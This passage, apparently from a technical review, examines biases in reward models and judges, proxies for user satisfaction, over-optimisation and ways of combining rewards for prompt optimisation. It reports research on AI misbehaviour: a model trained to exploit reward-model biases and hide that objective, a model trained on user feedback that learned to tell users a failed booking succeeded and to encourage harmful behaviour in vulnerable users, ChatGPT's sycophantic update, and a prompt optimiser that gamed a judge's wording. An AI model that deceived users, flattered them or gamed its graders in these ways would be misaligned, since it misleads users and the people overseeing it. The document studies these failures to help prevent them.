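A correction that pools all requests can also leave a length bias among responses to the same request. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of requests. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses to the same request, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within each request is the one that matters for GRPO, because GRPO compares candidates on the same questions.

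### Searching every possible one-word reply

Rewritten pairs test only the features that a researcher thinks of, but very short replies can be searched completely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

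The rankings differed even between reward models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to violent words and slurs. Another put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. It also scored "homosexuals" lower than almost any other token. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear often in the rejected responses in safety training data, so the reward model learns to penalise the names themselves.

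They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and for some of the models this remained true after they controlled for how positive each word was. A reward model should measure how good a reply is, not how familiar, so this bias seems to come from the language model it was built from.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models get value biases from their base models. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before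 any preference training.

The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It persisted with 13,000 to 77,000 preference pairs, and the Llama and Gemma versions came close together only with roughly 100,000. Even then, a gap remained with reward models built from a third family, Qwen. Public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their developers had used a method that preserves more of the base model.

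Correcting the preference data is therefore not always enough to remove a reward model's bias. Two reward models trained on identical human judgements could still favour different answers because they were built on different base models. The evidence comes mostly from one-word replies, so it is unclear how much the base model would affect the score of a full paragraph.

### Having a language model propose the biases

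For longer responses, Wang and colleagues automated the search. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests features that might explain the high scores. Other models then add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. The method keeps features that raise the reward but that a strong judge model rates unfavourably. It then generates variations on these features and repeats the process.

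The search found the reward model's preference for triple spaces because of a typo in one sampled response. The typo led the language model to propose spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalised spelling mistakes and repetition but rewarded the extra spaces.

A more serious finding involved questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding invented details to a response raised its reward by an average of 2.52, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a 93% chance that a person would prefer the version with those details. The judge preferred that version only 15.6% of the time.

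The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of 20 topics, and ten were replicated on new requests. Some biases appeared only on certain topics. For example, the reward model strongly preferred lists in how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of requests. A scorer can therefore pass a general test and still be biased on the task a designer is optimising a prompt for.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 scored pairs to identify six possible biases in another reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

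Judge models also have biases that are not on existing lists. In Lai, Ou and colleagues' *BiasScope* (2026), a language model rewrites the worse of two responses to include a known bias. When the judge wrongly prefers the rewritten response, the method examines the judge's explanation for signs of other biases. Those it found included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word.

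Adding the discovered features to wrong answers raised the error rates of seven small judge models by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The method found 14 to 48 biases per model, but these counts are less reliable. It counts a feature as a bias if it raises the error rate at all, so some of the increases may be due to chance.

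### Using prompt optimisation to describe a scorer

Researchers can also use reinforcement-learning prompt optimisation to find out what a reward model has learned. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to write grading instructions for a judge model, rewarding the policy according to how closely the judge's preferences matched the reward model's. The resulting instructions describe in readable form what the reward model favours.

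They applied this to two reward models. One was trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and its instructions describe a preference for accepting the user's premise, sounding confident and producing something concrete, such as code or a list, even if it contains minor inaccuracies. The other was trained on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its instructions penalise invented details and favour short refusals. The two groups also saw different requests and responses, so the contrast does not come only from their tastes.

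A third reward model compared web pages with the same content but different designs. It preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of that page's buttons did not work.

These descriptions are incomplete. On new pairs, a judge following the instructions agreed with the reward model trained on ordinary users about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreements may come from preferences missing from the instructions.

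### Auditing a model trained to exploit the biases

Another approach is to examine a model already trained to exploit a biased scorer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model to identify its hidden objective.

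In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public version of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model.

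These audits concern behaviour stored in a model's weights, which nobody can read directly. When the task model is frozen, what the policy has learned about the scorer can affect the task model only through the prompt. This makes an audit easier because auditors can read the prompt, but the prompt may still need testing, since a harmless-looking instruction can produce the feature that the scorer overrates.

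### A prompt fitted to the judge's vocabulary

Wahi's contract-review systems show how a prompt optimiser can find a hidden bias on its own. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the task model's explanation with a human reviewer's but relied too much on wording. In one case, the model and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, for different but valid reasons. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

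The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the model's precision in identifying faulty clauses did not change, so the gain came entirely from wording.

This was a search method, but a prompt policy trained on the same score would have had the same incentive. The preamble raises the score of every explanation by a similar amount, so the improvement is easy to detect even with few test cases. Better legal reasoning would help with only some of the clauses and would be harder to get by changing a prompt.

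A second judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Prompts trained on one judge's scores have also raised scores from judges not used in training, so agreement among judges can reflect a shared bias.

### Tuning a judge to agree with people

A designer can try to remove a judge's biases by rewriting its instructions until it agrees with human ratings. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. When the judge was wrong, it usually scored the code too high. It gave one service 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1 because the program never released memory and would eventually crash. The judge also approved of code that silently discarded every error, calling this defensive.

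Over four rounds of stricter definitions, limits on the score for known defects and instructions to reason step by step, the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round, Wahi left the grading criteria alone and made the judge write its explanation before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. When the score comes first, the judge can only use the explanation to justify one it has already given. The improvement is plausible but small, a net gain of five out of 54 code directories.

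During tuning, the judge agreed with the human ratings on 80% of a subset of 15 directories. With the same instructions, it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the judge gave the 15 directories the same scores in the full test, it agreed with the human ratings on only about 41% of the other 39.

Some of this drop may come from errors in the ratings used to test the judge, rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model tuned to match them rated the other 39. The lower figure therefore includes the judge's disagreements with that model as well as with the engineers.

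The sample was also small. Agreement on 12 of 15 directories gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%, which does not account for Wahi having tuned the judge on those directories. A designer who plans to optimise prompts against a judge therefore needs a larger set of human ratings that were not used to tune it.

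## How well the proxies track user satisfaction

Agreement with human ratings is only a partial test of a reward, because a prompt can improve one outcome, such as ratings, thumbs-ups or solved problems, while worsening another. Even a reward that correlates fairly well with satisfaction can produce little real improvement once a policy has searched through many prompts.

### Measures of satisfaction

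| Measure | How designers collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The user taps a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Very few users react |
| Stated rating | The user or a hired rater scores the conversation, for example from 1 to 7 | The rater may not know whether the answer was right |
| Preference | A person sees two answers and picks one | Both answers may be bad |
| Return visits | Logs show whether the user comes back within a set period | People return, or don't, for many other reasons |
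| Task success | A program or an expert checks the outcome | It works only for tasks with a checkable outcome |

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a Love reaction (a heart) to about 0.1% of its messages. Users whose rate of Love reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. An 8% rise in odds would lift a retention rate of 50% to about 52%, so even a large difference in reactions is associated with only a small difference in retention.

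Reactions also depend on the user. *Working with AI* (2025), which analyses conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, notes that people who do some kinds of task may be more critical than others. It therefore uses a language model to judge separately whether each conversation completed the user's task.

Hired raters are an imperfect substitute for users. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) found a correlation of only 0.22 between the ratings people gave after chatting with an Alexa socialbot and annotators' estimates of those ratings. Open-ended chat is probably especially hard for outsiders to judge because it has no clear goal.

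### Satisfaction without success

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether satisfaction indicates task success. AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and success depended mainly on whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Three people independently rated 150 of the conversations. Of those they rated as satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which is consistent with zero in a sample of this size. Ratings of clarity and perceived helpfulness predicted success no better.

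The customers were simulated and the raters were outsiders, so the result may overstate how often real customers miss a failure. But the same paper reports a similar gap in maths tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its measure of task effectiveness was itself a rating. Over 776 conversations with voice assistants, overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.78 with rated task effectiveness and 0.63 with naturalness. People are satisfied when they believe the assistant has done the job, and that belief can be wrong, for example when an agent says it has changed a booking but hasn't.

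A judge model given the outcome can do better than one given only the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge that rated how the conversation felt with one that was also given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the booking system. The last column gives the probability that a scorer rates a random success above a random failure, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Scorer | Failures among approved conversations | Failures overall | Success rated above failure |
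|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Judge that rates only the feel | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Judge that sees goal and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The judge that rates only how a response feels would reward a prompt policy for adding instructions to sound helpful and reassuring, even if those instructions didn't help with the customer's request.

### Ranking models is easier than ranking answers

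High correlations in this literature usually come from comparing whole models. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between models' scores on exam questions and how often people preferred their answers on a separate set of 47 questions. Models that differ widely in ability usually rank in the same order on any sensible measure, but prompts for one frozen model differ much less.

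*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the same scorers with individual human votes and with the ranking of models those votes produce. It uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with the voter on 67.7% of pairs, excluding ties, and the best reward model agreed on 66.6%. But GPT-4o's ranking of the 20 models in the data had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from human votes.

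Pairwise accuracy can be converted into a correlation. If a scorer's ratings and people's satisfaction are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the scorer orders a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

GPT-4o's accuracy of 67.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For comparison, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%. Individual votes are noisy, so GPT-4o's correlation with the average user's preference may be higher than 0.53.

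Bodhwani and colleagues found the same contrast. The judge that was given the agents' actions ranked 25 agents in almost the same order as their success rates (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs with very different success rates. Late in training, most of a prompt policy's candidates probably have success rates this close together.

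On individual conversations, how well a language-model judge tracks user satisfaction depends heavily on how the designer uses it. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model's direct estimates of overall user satisfaction had a correlation of only about 0.2 with human judges' ratings, even after calibration. The share of factually correct sentences did no better. The model's answers to eight narrower questions, combined and calibrated to each human judge, explained about three quarters of the variation in human ratings.

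Agreement with people also depends on which model is the judge. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had several language models rank text generators and compared their rankings with the choices of nine people. One judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, while another's had almost no correlation, partly because that judge often called both texts in a pair poor.

### Confidence and human ratings

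The evidence mostly supports the claim that confidence is only weakly related to satisfaction, but none of it measures exactly that relationship. In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues used to study typicality bias, base models favoured the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, which the formula above converts to correlations of 0.05 to 0.36.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It compared 300 human ratings of text quality with a detector's estimates of the probability that a machine wrote the text. The correlation was 0.10, which is consistent with zero. The paper argues that such detectors detect text generated by restricting a model to likely words, so their estimates are related to predictability but do not measure it.

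For some kinds of writing, the relationship is slightly reversed. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) examined 8,005 conference papers and found that reviewers gave marginally higher ratings to papers with higher perplexity. People wrote those papers, so this is weak evidence about a chatbot's answers.

A strong relationship that changes direction can also produce a weak overall correlation. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences with a wide range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings generally rose with log-probability but fell among the most probable sentences, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. This pattern is consistent with the turning point that Meister and colleagues proposed. If ratings rose over the lower half of the range and fell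 equally over the upper half, the correlation would be zero even though probability predicted every rating exactly. The average correlation therefore overstates the benefit of maximising probability.

Adding a judge model does not necessarily correct for this. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's perplexity on various texts with the grades it gave them as a judge. Grades for all 11 qualities, including originality and surprise, correlated negatively with perplexity, so the model tended to give lower grades to text it found less predictable. This comparison of two proxies is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that a confidence reward and a judge based on the same model can both favour predictable text.

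No published study appears to measure how a deployed chatbot's token probabilities relate to its users' ratings. It is also unknown whether confidence in the final answer alone would track satisfaction better than confidence in the whole response. Final-answer confidence is more informative on maths problems, but that would help with satisfaction only if users could tell which answers were right.

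### Reward-model accuracy and results after training

Frick and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce chatbots that people prefer. They used nine reward models to choose training examples for separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the copies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights towards preferred responses without a reinforcement-learning loop. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

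Five of the trained models scored higher than the original and four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. The best scored 38 points above the original, equivalent to beating it in about 55% of comparisons. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest score.

A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted these results, with a correlation of 0.77. How well it ranked the 20 models in the voting data barely predicted them, which makes sense because training compares similar answers from one model. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on that benchmark, so the scores varied little.

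With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics, so some of the best one's lead is probably due to luck.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used far more reward models but measured benchmark performance instead of human preference. Each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers, and the accuracy of these picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. The scores were much less useful for predicting results when 17 of the models served as rewards for PPO training. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained.

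Choosing among finished prompts resembles picking the best of 16 answers, so benchmark accuracy is probably a reasonable guide for that task. Training a prompt policy is closer to the PPO experiments, but nobody seems to have tested whether the reward model's base model matters when the policy writes prompts and another model answers.

### What a weak correlation costs

Suppose proxy score and user satisfaction, both measured in standard deviations from the average prompt, are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A prompt with proxy score $z$ then has an expected satisfaction of $rz$. If a designer tries 100 prompts with independent scores and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, that score is 2.51 on average. With $r = 0.3$, the chosen prompt's satisfaction is on average only 0.75.

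| Prompts tried | Gain on the proxy | Gain in satisfaction, $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Choosing the best of three prompts with an exact measure of satisfaction would gain 0.85, which is more than choosing the best of 100 gains with a proxy at $r = 0.3$. The prompt chosen from the 100 also has about a 22% chance of being worse than the average one. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.22 to the gain, while keeping 100 prompts and doubling the correlation to 0.6 adds 0.75.

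The gain in satisfaction is smaller still as a share of the measured improvement if the proxy is satisfaction plus independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that for normally distributed quality and noise, the real share of any improvement is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

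The share of the rise in the score that reflects a real gain in satisfaction is $r^2$, so with $r = 0.3$ it is only 9%. The rest is due to chance noise. Under these assumptions, though, more optimisation never lowers satisfaction on average.

### When errors have heavy tails

That reassuring conclusion depends on extreme errors being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse what happens when they are not. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve:

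$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

If a sum of two independent quantities is very large and only one has a heavy tail, the heavy-tailed one is probably responsible. So if the error in a proxy score has a much heavier tail than the true value, a prompt with an enormous score most likely has an enormous error and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the outputs that reach it falls back to the average, so selecting for high scores no longer improves quality.

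A KL penalty does not solve the problem. For example, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, and a policy moves a small share of its output to prompts with errors above some level. The table shows two ways to do this.

| Error exceeds | Original probability | New probability | Reward added, at least | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 10 | 0.001 |

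Both policies gain the same reward, but the second incurs almost no penalty. Since 99.99% of its prompts are the same as before, users would hardly notice a difference. This strategy fails when errors are normally distributed, because an error of 1,000 standard deviations would be so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores on random text and the other's scores on text from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. The best sequence scored only about two points above average, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13. These results suggest that the errors have light tails. However, the proof that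 light-tailed errors are safe also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, which is probably false in practice.

Accuracy and a grade from 1 to 5 have an upper limit, so neither can have a heavy upper tail. Self-certainty and the scores of most reward models have no upper limit. Capping the reward prevents the most extreme exploits but not ordinary ones, such as a prompt that earns the maximum grade for the wrong reason.

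### Over-optimisation curves

Errors in real proxies do more damage than independent normal noise would, because true quality eventually falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model's answers against those smaller models, tracking both the proxy score and the large model's "gold" score.

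With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly exploitation of the proxy cancels the improvement. When picking the best of $n$ answers, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

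Such a decline can arise, for example, if a scorer measures quality perfectly for 99% of prompts but overrates a random 1% by ten standard deviations. The highest-scoring of 30 prompts is then, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better in quality than the average prompt. The highest-scoring of 100 is only about 1.1 better, because a set of 100 is much more likely to include an overrated prompt.

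Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it ended the run closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at that distance. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their settings. If the same holds for prompts, a designer could get much of the penalty's benefit by saving prompts throughout training and testing them against a better measure of satisfaction.

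Later work supports the general pattern of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline caused by over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

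Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a designer can afford with more preference data. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 37% if every response is relevant. The KL divergence worth spending therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

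They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They conclude that optimising a reward behaves much like choosing from a list of normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which supports the arithmetic above.

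All three studies used a model in place of people, and optimisation changed either the answers or the answering model's weights. None of the studies reports values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a prompt policy.

### Training on what users like

Replacing the judge with real user feedback removes one source of error, but feedback is still a proxy. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses from Meta's chatbot to predict which would receive a Love reaction. The reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this score.

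They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a combination of helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, and tested it on real users with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No weight on Love | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

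Users often give a love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Love reactions had predicted return visits among ordinary users, but a goodbye they didn't ask for gives users no reason to return. A prompt policy could produce the same behaviour in a frozen model with a single instruction to end every reply with a warm farewell.

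The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, with Love reactions rising from about 0.10% to 0.13% of responses. This reward therefore provided no direct evidence of what nearly all users thought.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

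The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

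Before restoring the old model, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce much of the harm. If a prompt can make a model less sycophantic, another can probably make it more so, and thumbs-up data would reward a policy for finding such a prompt.

Average satisfaction can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

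In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage the behaviour, while still advising everyone else appropriately. A random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of these users.

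Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Adding safety data during training did little to reduce manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a judge model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show that a reward can be right for 98% of users and still train a model to harm the rest. They do not show how often real feedback would have this effect, because the simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit. A policy that writes a new prompt for each request could learn to treat dependent users differently if its input includes the user's background. A single prompt used for every request could have the same effect if it included an instruction to treat those users differently.

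## Combining rewards and reading prompts for exploits

No single proxy measures everything users want, so designers often combine several. How they combine them determines how much a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. Combining proxies does not remove their individual flaws, but because prompts are text, people can also read them to look for instructions that exploit the reward.

### Sums, products and thresholds

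Suppose a visitor asks when a museum opens on Sundays, and the right answer is 10:30. A designer sets the reward to one point for a correct answer plus a judge model's fluency grade from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Correct | Fluency | Sum | Product | Fluency, but only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunday open 10:30" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "The museum opens at 9:00 on Sundays, and we look forward to your visit." | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

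The sum ranks the fluent wrong answer first, because fluency can add four points and correctness only one. The last column applies a threshold, so an answer gets no points for fluency unless it is correct. Multiplying the scores gives the same result here because correctness is either 0 or 1.

Rescaling fluency to between 0 and 1 would put the correct answer ahead, by 1.25 to 1. But a sum can still favour the less accurate prompt when the designer averages scores over many questions. For example, one prompt might have an accuracy of 0.80 and an average fluency of 0.50, while another has 0.55 and 0.95. The second prompt has the higher sum (1.50 against 1.30) and the higher product (0.52 against 0.40), although it answers 25 more questions in every 100 incorrectly. Rejecting any prompt with an accuracy below 0.75 would leave only the first.

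Multiplying rewards favours balance, because two scores with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. But the scores must never be negative. Two bad scores of −5 and −4 multiply to 20, while two better scores of −1 and −1 multiply to 1. A designer therefore has to rescale log-probabilities and most reward-model scores before multiplying them.

Thresholds make a reward sparser, because all candidates below the required accuracy get the same score. They are also sensitive to noise. On 100 questions, a prompt with a true accuracy of 78% will score below 75% about one time in five.

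A softer version subtracts points in proportion to how far a score falls below the threshold, as Promptist's reward does for images that match the request poorly. Below the threshold, this penalty is only one term in a weighted sum, and in Promptist a higher aesthetic score outweighed it.

### A sum that sacrifices one goal

In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) compared ways of combining rewards when the goals conflict. They trained a policy like Deng and colleagues' to write five-token prompts to make a frozen GPT-2 turn modern English into Shakespearean English. Three models scored the outputs for keeping the original content, for style and for positive sentiment. The table gives averages over three training runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

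| Reward used in training | Content | Style | Sentiment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| Product of the three scores | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 44.0 |

Training on the average got the highest mean by producing very Shakespearean text that kept little of the original content. Training on the product kept much more of the content but lost 21 points of style and three of sentiment, so it is better only for a designer who cares enough about content to accept those losses. The comparison may favour the product slightly, because Jafari and colleagues took each method's results from the point in training where its average product was highest.

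Hypervolume treats each of a prompt's sampled outputs as a point and measures the region the points cover. With two scores, an output at (0.6, 0.3) covers an area of 0.18, and adding another at (0.3, 0.6) raises the total to 0.27. A single lucky output at (0.9, 0.9) covers 0.81 even if the others are all bad, so this reward is sensitive to outliers. The product reward averages over all 128 outputs, which limits the effect of any one of them.

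They also tried a method that looks for an update that improves every score at once. It reached only 22.4 for content and had the lowest mean of the four.

The choice of method mattered much less on German-to-English translation. Replacing the average with the product raised the content score by 0.9 points and changed the other two by 0.3 or less. Two of the three rewards measured similarity to the same reference translation, so they probably conflicted less often.

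Combining rewards by product or hypervolume cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In one output, "crimes" became "good deeds", which made the sentence more positive but changed its meaning.

### Perplexity as a small penalty

A confidence reward can be useful when its weight is too small to outweigh correctness. Kong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *QPO*, trained GPT-2 to write a prompt for each question put to a frozen Llama-2-7B chat model. When the task model received no worked examples, the reward for a question was

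$$R=\mathbb{1}\{\hat y=y\}-\frac{\text{perplexity}(\hat y)}{10}$$

where $\hat y$ is the task model's answer, $y$ is the reference answer, and the first term is 1 if they match and 0 if not. They then added the prompt's average accuracy over all the questions. The perplexity reward in *PRewrite* used the correct label, whereas this one uses whatever answer the model gave, so it penalises hesitation in right and wrong answers alike.

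If the model divides all its probability among four labels, its most probable label has a probability of at least 25%. The perplexity of a one-token answer is then between 1 and 4, and the penalty is between 0.1 and 0.4. A correct answer scores at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most −0.1, so the penalty can affect the ranking among correct answers or among wrong ones, but it can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one. At higher perplexities it can, because a correct answer with a perplexity above 11 scores less than a fully confident wrong one.

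Average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks rose from 67.6% without the penalty to 70.9% with it, and every task improved, by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Kong, Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to finer distinctions between prompts that both passed or both failed on the same question. The experiment does not show whether confidence itself helped or whether another graded score would have worked as well. When the task model did receive worked examples, they dropped perplexity and averaged correctness over several sets of examples, which they considered more stable.

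The policy also had little opportunity to exploit the penalty. It learned from records of prompts the researchers had already tested, starting with 150, and added new ones in only three rounds. A policy that wrote and scored new prompts at every step could search much harder for wording that made the task model confident.

### Constraints with adaptive weights

Some requirements are limits, not goals to maximise. A company might accept a customer-service agent that transfers 35% of its conversations to a person but see no benefit in reducing that to 5%. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, search for the prompt that completes the most tasks while staying within several such limits. They score a prompt $p$ by

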